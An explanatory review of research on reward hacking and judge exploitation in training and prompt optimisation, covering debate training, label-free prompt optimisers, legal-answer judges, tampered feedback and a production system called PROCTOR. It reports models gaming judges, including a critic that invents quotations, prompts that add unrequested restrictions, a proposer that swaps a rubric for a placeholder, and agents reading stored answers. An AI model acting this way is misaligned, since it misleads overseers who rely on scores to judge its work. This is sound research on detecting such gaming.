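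With debate, the judge's verdicts kept a stable level of agreement with the answer key for much longer. Held-out accuracy peaked at 72.6% when training on the judge alone and 77.3% when training on the answer key. Debate reached 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap between them. This two-point gain is modest, but it understates the practical benefit, because the researchers used the answer key to find each method's peak. Without a key, nobody would know when to stop training on the judge alone before accuracy falls, whereas accuracy under debate levelled off after its peak.

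A rebuttal from the solver made no difference with the standard judge, but with the weakened judge it raised accuracy almost to the level that the standard judge achieved with a single critique. Other attempts to prevent exploitation failed. The solver exploited the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it scored them one at a time. Making the solver write in short numbered steps also sped up exploitation. In preliminary experiments, a critic that did not train alongside the solver gave no benefit.

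Debate also lets a second model, the critic, exploit the judge. In early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The main results depend on limiting critiques to 150 words, which may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Even within the limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution.

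In the reward curves, training on the answer key produced a much larger gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones than training on a judge did. Kenton and colleagues infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics, since one trick can work on every problem, which may be why exploitation is hard to contain. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that policies trained on factual questions memorised, one question at a time, the wrong answers that a judge rewarded, and very little of that carried over to new questions. Exploiting a reward for long answers, by contrast, carried over in all eight runs.

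Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further than the capability-gap account in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanies the paper. They hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. If so, making the judge more accurate or more capable relative to the policy would not be enough. For tasks without an answer key, they suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the true score. Zhou's experiments give reason for caution about that plan. Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of the wrong answers produced by the original self-play, although it had no part in that self-play and was more than three times the size of the policy.

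## Optimising prompts without labelled examples

The mathematics experiments trained a model's weights, which most companies that build on a language model never do. They write a prompt, try it on a few inputs and adjust it. An optimiser such as GEPA can automate the adjustments, but it needs a score, and a new task often has no labelled examples (inputs paired with their right answers) to compute it from. Some newer methods replace the labels with a judge's preference between two outputs.

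### A judge that never sees the prompts

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) describes a loop that needs only a starting prompt and a few sentences of criteria. The loop keeps a pool of prompts. In each of 15 rounds, it draws two at random, runs GPT-4o with each, and shows the outputs and the criteria to a judge, GPT-5. The judge picks the better outputs and explains what the others lacked. GPT-5 also acts as the proposer, which uses this feedback to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool. If the user supplies only one prompt, GPT-4.1 first writes a variant for comparison.

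PrefPO's judge sees GPT-4o's outputs but not the prompts that produced them, so a rewritten prompt can win only by changing those outputs. A judge that read the prompts might favour one for promising careful, accurate answers, even if the answers were no better. Prompts can still exploit the judge through the outputs, for example by telling GPT-4o to add headings, sound certain or address the judge. The proposer also has a lot of information about the judge, including the criteria, the whole exchange that led to the verdict and, through OpenAI's interface, the judge's hidden reasoning.

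Hiding the prompts from the judge also has a drawback, because the judge can't detect that a rewrite has changed the task if the outputs still meet the criteria.

### Results with and without labels

Singhal and colleagues tested PrefPO on nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems with known answers. The labelled version showed the judge the right answers to 50 training questions, and the unlabelled version left the answers out. On six tasks the two versions scored within 1.5 percentage points of each other. On the other three, the unlabelled version was worse by 9 points (recommending films), 11 points (naming a shape from its drawing code) and 14 points (working out whom a pronoun refers to). Over all nine tasks, the unlabelled version averaged 83.9% and the labelled version 87.5%. GPT-4o scored 82.9% with an existing prompt that contained three worked examples,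 so the unlabelled version gained only about one point for someone able to write three examples.

Even this version probably used some labels. For tasks with a validation set, the paper's method returns the prompt that scores best on it, and the BIG-Bench Hard tasks had labelled validation sets of up to 100 questions. If the unlabelled runs followed that rule, they used the judge to guide the rewriting but labels to select the final prompt.

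On the pronoun task, the judge without labels picked the better of two prompts only 42% to 54% of the time, even though the researchers counted ties as successes. Showing it more questions didn't help. With labels and 50 questions, it was right 90% of the time. The average unlabelled rewrite lowered accuracy by three to five points, yet the runs ended at 67.7%, well above GPT-4o's 54.8% with a plain prompt. That gain must have come largely from something other than the judge, most likely the starting prompts, one of which asked for step-by-step thinking, and the final choice on the validation set. A judge that does no better than chance may be choosing at random, or it may consistently prefer something unrelated to correctness. Only a consistent preference can be exploited, and the published figures don't show whether this judge had one.

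The other test set, IFEval-Hard, has no answer key. It is drawn from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a banned letter. Singhal and colleagues kept the 148 prompts on which GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts, and optimised each one separately. The judge read the requirements in plain English. A final prompt counted as a success only if all 20 of its responses passed the program's checks. A prompt whose responses each had a 95% chance of passing would meet that standard only about 36% of the time. PrefPO succeeded on 82.4% of the tasks. TextGrad, an older method that repeatedly revises a single prompt using a model's criticism of its outputs, succeeded on 84.5%. The margins of error are about six points either way, so neither method is clearly better.

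These tasks suit a label-free judge unusually well. Reading a poem is enough to tell whether it avoids commas, and the judge picked the better prompt 82% of the time. The researchers also used the program in the optimisation. After the last round, they ran each prompt in the pool 20 times and kept the first that passed every time, or the one with the highest pass rate if none did. The 82.4% is therefore the combined result of the judge and the program, so it is not strictly an independent check, and an unverifiable task would have no program for making that final selection.

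The same caution applies to the paper's advice on spending. With GPT-4o as both judge and proposer, PrefPO succeeded on 68.2% of IFEval-Hard. Upgrading the proposer to GPT-5 added 11.5 points, while upgrading the judge instead added 6.1, so Singhal and colleagues recommend putting a limited budget into the proposer. That makes sense when a program scores the final result. When only the judge decides, it pairs a strong writer with a weak judge, the combination Kenton and colleagues warn about.

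### Prompt hacking

Some of the prompts that passed had changed the task. One IFEval-Hard prompt required at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's rewrite required exactly 65. GPT-4o counts sentences badly, so aiming well above the minimum makes a pass more likely, but the user had not asked for a fixed length. Singhal and colleagues use the term "prompt hacking" for adding restrictions beyond the criteria to make passing easier. Other rewrites lowered a 300-word limit to 200, or banned words that the task allowed.

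Optimisers can add restrictions that go far beyond the requirement they are meant to protect. One task was to write a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, and the only difficult requirement was to end on a set phrase. TextGrad's final prompt was 4,002 characters long and banned quotation marks, apostrophes, contractions and accented letters from the entire poem. PrefPO reached the same 100% pass rate with a 350-character prompt.

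Prompt hacking differs from the mathematics experiments, where the judges accepted wrong answers, because its outputs do meet the written criteria, as the program confirms. Any loss is in qualities that nobody wrote down. A careful human writer might also aim for 65 sentences when 50 are required. Singhal and colleagues state that the added restrictions make responses worse, but they didn't measure this. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) provides some indirect support, citing a 2024 comparison in which format restrictions lowered reasoning performance and stricter ones lowered it further.

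The researchers counted hacks with another judge, GPT-4.1, taking the majority of three verdicts on each prompt. It flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts, 37% of PrefPO's, and 31% from a version of PrefPO that told the proposer to make minimal changes. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts. One of these was a request for startup ideas for developing regions, with an instruction to respond in English. The criteria didn't mention language, so GPT-4.1 treated this ordinary instruction as a possible hack.

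The three verdicts were unanimous for 83% to 91% of the prompts, but this shows only that GPT-4.1's verdicts are consistent. No human checked the flags. The paper's human evaluation instead measured what it calls prompt hygiene, meaning how readable, well specified and maintainable a prompt is. Sixteen researchers and engineers at Distyl AI, which developed PrefPO, rated prompts for ten tasks without knowing which method had written them. They gave PrefPO 3.5 out of 6 and TextGrad 2.6, close to the language model's own ratings of 3.8 and 2.8. Agreement among the raters was poor, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper acknowledges both weaknesses.

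Length also complicates the comparison. GPT-4.1 had instructions to check each prompt line by line and fail it for a single unnecessary restriction, so a longer prompt had more chances to fail. TextGrad's prompts averaged 14.7 times the original length and PrefPO's 4.7 times. If restrictions were equally common per character in both, PrefPO's failure rate of 37% would imply a rate of 1 − 0.63^(14.7/4.7), or about 76%, for TextGrad. On this rough calculation, most of the difference between the methods could come from the length of TextGrad's prompts. The extra restrictions would still be there, but they would be weak evidence for one explanation Singhal and colleagues suggest, that comparing outputs in pairs makes an optimiser less likely to game its criteria. Their other suggestion is that PrefPO spreads its edits over a pool of prompts while TextGrad makes them all to one, which would explain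 both the greater length and the higher failure rate.

### Choosing which prompts to compare

PrefPO picks its pairs at random, which wastes verdicts on prompts that have already lost several times. Twenty prompts form 190 pairs and fifty form 1,225, and each pair needs testing on several questions. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of pairs as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between machines that have paid well and machines that might pay better. Here each play is a duel between two prompts on the same question. The aim is to find the prompt that beats the most rivals, where beating a rival means winning more than half of the duels against it.

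The optimiser records how often each prompt i has beaten each prompt j, written W_ij, and expresses what it knows about i's chance of winning as a probability distribution, Beta(W_ij + 1, W_ji + 1). The distribution is wide after a few duels and narrows with more. Each round has three steps:

1. The optimiser shortlists the prompts that would beat the most rivals if every uncertain match-up went their way. It then draws a random value from each distribution and picks the shortlisted prompt that wins the most match-ups in that draw.
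2. It sets aside the rivals that this prompt has clearly beaten, draws new values for the rest, and picks the rival with the best chance of winning.
3. The judge compares the two prompts' outputs, in random order, and the optimiser updates the win counts.

The optimiser randomly draws a win rate for each pair of prompts from the range that their past duels make plausible. A prompt that has won 3 of 4 duels against a rival still comes out as the loser in 19% of draws, so a rematch is fairly likely. After 30 wins in 40 duels, that happens in less than one in a thousand draws, and the optimiser uses the judge to compare other prompts instead. At set intervals, it also replaces the weakest prompts with variations of the strongest.

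With Llama 3.3 70B in every role, this method was the most accurate of those that used no labels on 13 of 16 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. It scored 64.1% on a task about tracking swapped objects, compared with 54.3% for the best alternative. The judge also chose the final prompt in these results, unlike in PrefPO's.

The random draws cope well with a judge that makes occasional mistakes, because further duels average them out, but they can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. An efficient search finds the judge's favourite prompt sooner, which is useful only if that prompt is also good. When the two prompts gave different answers on the shape-naming task, Llama 3.3 chose the correct one only 59% of the time, compared with 89% on the object-tracking task. In a test with 20 prompts of known accuracy, the leading prompt for shapes stayed between sixth and eighth best however long the duels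 continued. With a perfect judge, the best prompt took the lead by the fourth round.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy was lost by letting the judge choose the final prompt. From the same pools of prompts, they picked one by the judge's duels and another by accuracy on labelled questions. On the shape task, the judge's choice scored 59.8% on new questions and the labelled choice scored 71.2%, so the loop had produced a much better prompt than the one it returned. Replacing Llama with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised judging accuracy on this task from 59% to 87% and led to better prompts. Keeping a few dozen labelled questions for the final choice might be a cheaper fix.

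For open-ended questions, Wu and colleagues used MS MARCO, a set of real search queries with human-written answers. Llama 3.3 again wrote the prompts and judged the duels. It also gave the final marks from 1 to 5, this time with access to the reference answers. To test whether the result depended on Llama's own preferences, the researchers had four other models re-mark answers produced with ten prompts from their method and ten from SPO, a rival label-free method. All four gave the new method higher marks, by 0.09 to 0.20 points, compared with Llama's margin of 0.18. Ten student volunteers also compared 20 pairs of answers that Llama had marked differently, and on average 87% of them agreed with Llama.

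These checks support the ranking of the two methods. They don't test for overoptimisation, which would require following one method's prompts until quality fell. Scores on MS MARCO were still rising after 15 rounds, but they came from the same model that had judged the duels. The paper warns that its optimiser may favour styles the judge is biased towards.

Choosing prompts by pairwise judging worked better than having the judge score each prompt's answers from 1 to 5 in seven of eight comparisons. Kenton and colleagues found that when they trained a model's weights, the model exploited the judge faster under pairwise judging. These results can both be true, because picking from 50 existing prompts puts little optimisation pressure on the judge, so precision matters most, while long training gives a model time to learn whatever the judge's comparisons reward.

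### Lenient and strict judges of legal answers

If a prompt scores better only because it suits one judge's preferences, its gains should shrink when another judge marks the answers. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on questions from Swiss law examinations. The researchers tuned prompts for four models, using either the lenient Qwen3-32B or the stricter DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. In each of six rounds, the model being tuned edited its own prompt to fix faults in answers that had scored below those from the original prompt. Both judges then marked answers to 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gains over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

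| Model answering | Tuned to lenient, marked by lenient | Tuned to strict, marked by lenient | Tuned to strict, marked by strict | Tuned to lenient, marked by strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 2.31 | 3.40 | 7.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 1.00 | 2.79 | 3.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.21 | 4.72 | 3.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 5.77 | 5.97 | 12.06 |

Prompts tuned to the lenient judge always gained more than prompts tuned to the strict judge when the lenient judge marked the answers, and for three of the four models they also gained more when the strict judge did the marking. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the kind of criticism each judge gave. The strict judge objected to things that should not have been in the answer, so the resulting prompts filled up with prohibitions and details of particular cases, including one about a specific article of the criminal code.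 The lenient judge mostly pointed out omissions, which led to general plans for structuring a legal answer. They recommend tuning to a lenient judge.

The evidence for that advice is weak. It comes from only two judges, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, which differ in many ways besides leniency, and each combination of model and judge had only one optimisation run.

It is also uncertain how much the answers improved. A gain that carries over to a second judge is more than a quirk of the first, but both judges may share a weakness, as the judges in Zhou's experiments did. The only other check was the researchers' own reading of ten questions, which they chose because the marks had risen most. They found more detailed and legally plausible analysis. Every improved answer was also longer than the one it replaced, and the judges did not mark answers down for length even when they remarked on it. Blind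 marking of a random sample by lawyers would help to separate improvements in the legal analysis from the effect of length.

### Whether several judges help

One possible remedy is to use several judges, since a prompt would have to satisfy all of them. Elganayni and colleagues tried this with one model, Qwen3-32B, and gave each answer the lowest mark from any judge on the panel. The score rose by 0.79 points, but the scores before and after each had a standard error of about 0.5, so the gain may be noise. When single judges marked the answers, the resulting prompt gained 0.99 points with Qwen3-32B and lost 0.78 with DeepSeek-V3.

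The researchers blame conflicting advice, as one judge asked for more and another for less. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* describes a similar problem in work by Darshan and Divekar, who optimised prompts for several criteria at once and did no better than the starting prompt in 6 of 10 set-ups. But a panel that blocked exploitation would also produce small gains, because prompts could no longer gain points by exploiting the judges. The panel experiment had no independent check of the answers' legal quality, which would be needed to choose between these explanations.

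Panels mark fixed answers more accurately than single judges do. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law, reports from earlier work on examination scripts that pooling three models raised agreement with expert markers by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The benchmark uses the median of three judges from different developers, so one unusually generous judge has little effect. To raise the median, an optimiser has to get higher marks from two of the three judges, and to raise the lowest mark it has to get a higher mark from whichever judge is harshest. Neither is difficult if the judges share a weakness. None of these legal studies measured exploitation of a panel, but Zhou's mathematics experiments did. A policy trained against a panel that accepted answers only unanimously learned to get more wrong answers accepted.

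### When someone tampers with the feedback

The bad advice discussed so far came from judges that nobody had tampered with. A proposer will also follow feedback that an attacker has altered, as Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*. They tested prompt optimisers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used to measure how often a system complies. Manipulated feedback raised the success rate of these requests by up to 48 percentage points, and the systems were much more vulnerable to it than to tampering with the queries alone. One attack added a fake reward to the feedback, without access to the model that computes the real one, and raised the success rate by 23 points. A simple defence that highlights parts of the optimiser's input cut this increase to 7 points and left the prompts as useful as before. It was designed for tampering, and there is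 no reason to expect it to catch a judge's own mistakes.

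## Prompt optimisation in production for contract review and code quality

Companies also run these loops on their own documents and code, where the stored labels and the scoring software can be as wrong as the judge. Wahi ran such loops in production for months and described the failures in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (September 2026). The runs covered ten evaluation suites, each a set of 9 to 100 test cases for one task, such as finding clauses in a commercial contract that break the company's rules. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases.

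The study contains two loops. The first improves the task prompt for an agent that reviews contracts. Each test case has a stored answer that gives the offending passage and the reason it breaks a rule. Software measures how far the agent's passage overlaps with the stored one, and a judge assesses the findings and the explanation. The second loop improves the judge's own prompt. In this loop the judge rates code from 1 to 5, and its prompt is scored by how closely those ratings match reference ratings for 54 software repositories. Judge exploitation can happen only in the first loop, because the second is scored against the reference ratings.

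### Writing in the judge's vocabulary

One judge in the contract loop compared the agent's explanation of each defect with the stored explanation and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. Without any hint from Wahi about this weighting, the proposer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of the favoured terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but according to Wahi, the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change. Precision served as a check on the judge because it depends on the stored labels, not on how the agent words its explanations.

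Wahi calls the gain "lexical camouflage", but some of the explanations may have deserved to pass all along. The same kind of judge had been failing correct explanations for lacking an expected phrase. In one case, the agent and the human reviewer both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement. The agent's reason was that the contractor could not control whether the target was met, and the reviewer's was that such a term belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the agent's explanation for lacking the standard phrase.

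If 80% of the explanations were sound from the start and the judge had been rejecting most of them for their wording, the preamble would have corrected those errors and the new pass rate of 80% would be accurate. If only 23% were sound, Zhou's formula for the pass rate implies that the judge's false-positive rate rose from zero to 74%. Both cases count as judge exploitation, but only the second would leave a company relying on bad explanations. Precision can't distinguish the two cases, because it measures which clauses the agent flags and not why. To distinguish them, an expert would have to mark explanations from before and after the preamble was added.

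The two percentages may also come from different numbers of cases. For totals up to 100, only 65 can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%. If the suite had fewer than 65 cases, the judge must have graded a different number of explanations each time, perhaps because it graded only those for correctly flagged clauses.

### Failures in the parser and the labels

In an early version of Wahi's second loop, the proposer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without the fields that the scoring software expected, and the software silently filled in a 3 for every rating. The original judge had given mostly 4s and 5s, which were too high, so a constant 3 reduced the mean absolute error (the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings) from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop promoted the placeholder as its best rubric, and only a human audit caught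 the mistake. Constant ratings cannot distinguish good code from bad, so any measure of whether better code received higher ratings would have exposed the failure.

A parsing failure could also cause the loop to discard a good prompt. One rewrite asked the agent for a list of findings where the software expected a single record, and the scoring script crashed even though the findings were correct.

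*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* shows in a controlled experiment how lenient scoring software can hide such faults even without a judge. The starting prompt told Claude Haiku 4.5 to reply with only one JSON object (a structured record). GEPA and two other optimisers rewrote it for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. The scoring software accepted the first JSON object anywhere in the response. The new prompts led the model to write its reasoning before the object, and accuracy rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%. But responses were limited to 200 tokens, and between 14% and 47% of them reached the limit before giving any answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, every response finished and accuracy rose further, to between 55% and 64%. Between 26% and 62% of responses still had reasoning before the object, and a stricter program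 would have rejected them.

Wrong labels did more damage than the parser. In Wahi's contract suites, an import script turned reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular piece of text. Where the text was missing, the script recorded "no violation", even if the reviewer's comment described one. It therefore labelled an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. The proposer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The score went up and the agent got worse at its job, as happens in overoptimisation, but the judge had applied the label correctly, and a more accurate judge would have made the same decision.

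In some early runs, agents also had access to the stored answers, which gave them perfect scores without any help from the judge's errors.

### A lenient judge and six attempts to correct it

The code judge was often too generous. It gave 4 out of 5 to a library that had production passwords written into the code and silently discarded every error raised during parsing, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Defensive code anticipates and handles errors, but this code hid them from anyone who might fix the cause. The judge had identified the relevant lines and roughly what they did, so telling it to read more carefully would not have helped. It also gave 4 for robustness to a service that kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash the service under heavy use. The human expert gave that service 1.

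A contract judge made the opposite kind of mistake. It failed an agent for missing a stray semicolon, even though the agent had flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal in the same clause.

Wahi tried to correct the code judge in six rounds. The table adds the number of repositories behind each percentage.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
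|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each rating | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on ratings for server code that leaks memory | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on ratings for interface code that never closes its subscriptions | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale placed before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

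Rounds 2 to 5 changed the rubric's instructions on what to value, and exact agreement never rose above its starting point. Round 6 kept the rubric's wording and changed only the order of the output. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so the judge can use its rationale to choose the score only if it writes the rationale first. Wahi concludes more generally that a judge may ignore an instruction but cannot avoid a fixed order of output.

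The evidence for that lesson is thin. The rise from 42.6% to 51.9% is a net gain of five repositories, and the gain over the original rubric is only three. Wahi ran each version once. Even if round 6 lost none of the earlier matches, chance alone would produce five changes in the same direction one time in sixteen, and three changes one time in four. The drop in mean error makes a real improvement more likely, but it comes from the same run.

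The reference ratings are also weak. Human experts rated only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model calibrated against those experts rated the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement between two models. Wahi reports that a prompt tuned on a subset of 15 repositories reached 80% agreement with human labels there but 51.9% on all 54, and interprets the drop as overfitting. If the experts rated those same 15 repositories, the judge matched the experts on 12 of 15 and the labelling model on 16 of 39, so some of the drop could come from the model's labels.

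### When reasons should come first

Other experiments give mixed results on the effect of asking a judge for its score before its reasons. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had four GPT models rate the problems in sets of dialogues from 1 (none) to 10 (severe). An early version of GPT-4 averaged 3.26 when it wrote the score first and 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first, although the reasons were similar. A later version gave nearly the same ratings either way. The order can therefore make a judge harsher, but without human ratings for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the harsher ratings were better.

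Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that judges did better overall when they wrote the verdict before the critique. The judges checked medical and scientific answers against rubrics, and their accuracy was measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Verdict-first judges were the most accurate in five of eight settings, and small models trained on their verdicts scored best in 12 of 16. The authors suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. Verdict-first judges also accepted more answers, both good and bad, than judges that wrote the critique first.

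Writing reasons first may tend to make a judge stricter, which would explain both sets of results. Greater strictness would help a judge that is too generous, as Wahi's was, and hurt one that already rejects good work. If so, round 6 may have lowered ratings in general without making the judge much better at telling good code from bad. Comparing the judge's average rating before and after the change would help test this.

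Whether a judge should explain before scoring also depends on how the software reads the score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) averaged all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. With this method, judges that gave no explanation were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. After writing an explanation, a judge tends to be almost certain of one number, so the average contains less information about close calls. When the software read only GPT-4o's most likely score, which is closer to Wahi's arrangement, explaining first was slightly better on the RewardBench test set, at 85.1% against 84.0%. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, removing the explanation generally made verdicts worse on easy comparisons, while on hard ones a few of the strongest models stayed stable or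 improved slightly. Changing the order is therefore easy to test for anyone with expert ratings, but it won't help in every case.

Wahi's other conclusion, that rewriting a rubric soon stops helping, may be too pessimistic. *SPLICE* (2026) also applies its prompt optimiser to a judge's rubric, using human ratings of chatbot answers as the target. With the starting rubric, the judges' scores already had an average rank correlation of 0.555 with the human ratings across six models. Repeated rounds of critique and selection found a better rubric than drawing up to 15 rewrites and keeping the best. The improved rubric marked two of the rated qualities as "descriptive only" and included an instruction not to lower the overall score because of them. Wahi's four rewrites mostly added warnings and limits, so a wider search with better labels might have found a better rubric.

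### Who can accept an edit

Wahi's main response to these failures is a system called PROCTOR, which reduces the judge's control over the task-prompt loop. An orchestrator controls all files and tools. The Critic model diagnoses the agent's failures, the Optimizer model drafts an edit to the prompt, and the Teacher model judges the edit before it is tried. These three models receive only the text the orchestrator passes them, and none can change the prompt. The agent under test works in a sealed environment with no file access and nothing left over from earlier runs.

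An edit has to pass three gates in order:

1. Software rejects the edit if it adds more than one example or changes more than two instructions (five if the Critic has called for a restructuring). It also rejects edits that tell the agent to read files, search the web or run commands, and edits that break the prompt's structure or change its promised output format.
2. The Teacher reads the edit and grades how well it should generalise, whether it fits the prompt's structure, how concise it is and whether the agent could carry it out.
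3. The orchestrator applies the edit, runs the test suite again and reverses the edit if the score has dropped.

The Teacher can block an edit that the software in the first gate has passed, but it cannot overrule a rejection. This order also reduces token use. In one run on the 100-case suite, the three models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose, draft and review, while running the suite used about 45 million.

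The Teacher's hardest task is to tell memorisation from legitimate detail. A limit on contract length is legitimate if it comes from the company's policy, but it is memorisation if the proposer inferred it from three failing cases. The wording can be identical in both cases, so software cannot tell them apart, and a Teacher without access to the policy could only guess. Wahi adds some simpler protections, such as replacing names and dates in examples with placeholders and having the Teacher look for runs of about ten words copied from a test case.

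Each gate can only reject edits, so adding one cannot let through an edit that the others would have stopped, but it can reject many good edits. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* tested two simple gates on requirements that the main score ignored, such as citing sources. The first gate rejected any prompt that did worse than the original on any of these requirements. On HotpotQA, it rejected all 21 rewritten prompts, which lost the entire gain in accuracy. In three runs, even the original prompt failed this gate by one or two cases when retested. The second gate gave a response a score of zero if it broke any requirement. Under this rule, GEPA lost 6 points of accuracy and TextGrad lost 14. The third optimiser, MIPROv2, returned the original prompt in all six runs. Over 90% of that prompt's responses already broke the format rule, so nearly every response scored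 zero and the search had little basis for choosing between prompts.

### Held-out cases and cases nobody can pass

PROCTOR also hides some test cases from the Critic, the Optimizer and the Teacher from the start. After each round, the orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate on these cases, not the details of the failures. If the score rises on the visible cases but not on the hidden ones, the loop has probably memorised the visible ones. Microsoft's *SkillOpt*, a similar system for improving agents' instructions, uses held-out validation for the same reason. A revision that looks sensible can otherwise make the agent worse without anyone noticing.

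In PROCTOR, suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set, and most larger suites hold out only four to eight cases. Wahi argues for generalisation only on the 100-case suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points (nine cases) on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points (two cases) on the 19 hidden ones. Rerunning an unchanged suite typically changed the result by up to one case, so the close match between the percentages is weak evidence of generalisation.

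Held-out cases would not have exposed the vocabulary exploit either. The preamble appears in every explanation, and the same judge scores the held-out cases, so their scores would have risen too.

The last safeguard came from an accident in one 47-case contract suite, where a stored answer required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a serious violation. No agent would give that answer from reading the contract alone, so when some runs scored 100%, Wahi knew that the agents had seen the stored answers. PROCTOR now plants such a case on purpose, and a perfect score blocks promotion until someone has checked for a leak.

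*ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies the same idea to programming on a larger scale. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter tests so that they contradict the written specification. Any program that passes them has therefore violated the specification. Researchers can use a benchmark of such tasks to measure how often a model does this, while a single planted case can only show that it happened.

An unpassable case detects an agent that obtains the stored answer. It would not have detected the vocabulary exploit, because a preamble of legal terms does not make an agent flag a full stop. An agent that used the other stored answers but deliberately failed this case would also go undetected.

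### What the rejections show

Over about fifty rounds, Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Score fell when the suite ran again | 6 |
| Edit told the agent to use files or commands | 3 |
| Edit added too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed an unpassable case | 1 |

The log is less impressive than Wahi's description of each of these as a bad promotion that did not happen. The placeholder is the incident in which the loop did promote the empty rubric and a human caught it. The unpassable case is the accidental discovery of the leaked answers. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the models' instructions allowed three examples and the software allowed only one, so the blocked edits may have been good.

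The Teacher had approved all six edits that were later reversed, including one that lowered a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading a prompt is evidently a poor way to predict what it will do. Edits are also optimised against the Teacher, because the Optimizer sees the objections to a rejected edit and may revise it up to three times. The final version may be better or may only suit the Teacher better. Wahi points out this risk and limits the number of attempts partly because of it.

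None of the 13 entries shows the system catching judge exploitation. The vocabulary edit would probably have passed the software checks, since it needed only a small change to the instructions and no tools or new output format. It would then have raised the suite's score, so the third gate would have kept it too. The Teacher might have objected to the preamble, but it is another judge from the same model family.

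Wahi marks three kinds of failure as open, meaning that no mechanical check addresses them. They include ranking a trivial defect above a serious one and rejecting a correct explanation because of its wording. As a partial remedy for leniency, Wahi proposes but has not tested splitting the code judge into four roles: one model lists the facts, two argue for and against the code, and a fourth decides. A confirmed memory leak would automatically limit the robustness rating to 2. Similar limits had no effect when given as instructions in rounds 3 and 5. Software could enforce them, but a model would still have to decide whether the leak was there.

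The study is one author's account of internal systems that outsiders cannot inspect, and all the models it uses come from one company's model family. Wahi recorded the failures while doing other work, so their number does not measure how common each type is. Wahi leaves the comparison of PROCTOR with an ordinary optimiser to a companion paper. The failures are still useful evidence, because a single case is enough to show that a loop can promote an empty rubric or delete correct rules. The evidence that PROCTOR prevents such failures is much weaker.

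### Running the loop without labels

Wahi's loops had a stored answer for every case, even if some were wrong. A team working on a truly unverifiable task would have none, and some of the safeguards would remain more effective than others.

Separate roles, the sealed environment and the software checks need no labels, so they would still stop an edit that breaks the output format or tells the agent to search for files. But they control how the loop changes the prompt and do not measure whether the work has improved.

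Without labels, the judge would have to score the held-out documents. They could still reveal a prompt that works only on the documents it was tuned on, but not one that exploits the judge on every document. Rerunning the suite, the gate that accounted for six of the 13 rejections, has the same weakness, because the decision to keep or reverse an edit would depend entirely on the judge's scores. The vocabulary exploit would look like a success, with a pass rate of 80% and no precision figure to cast doubt on it.

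The team could keep unpassable cases in a different form by writing a few for which it knows that no good answer exists, such as a request to summarise the payment terms of a contract whose payment pages have been removed. A high score for an invented summary would show that the judge accepts fabrication. Each case is a label written by hand, but writing a handful takes far less work than labelling a whole suite.

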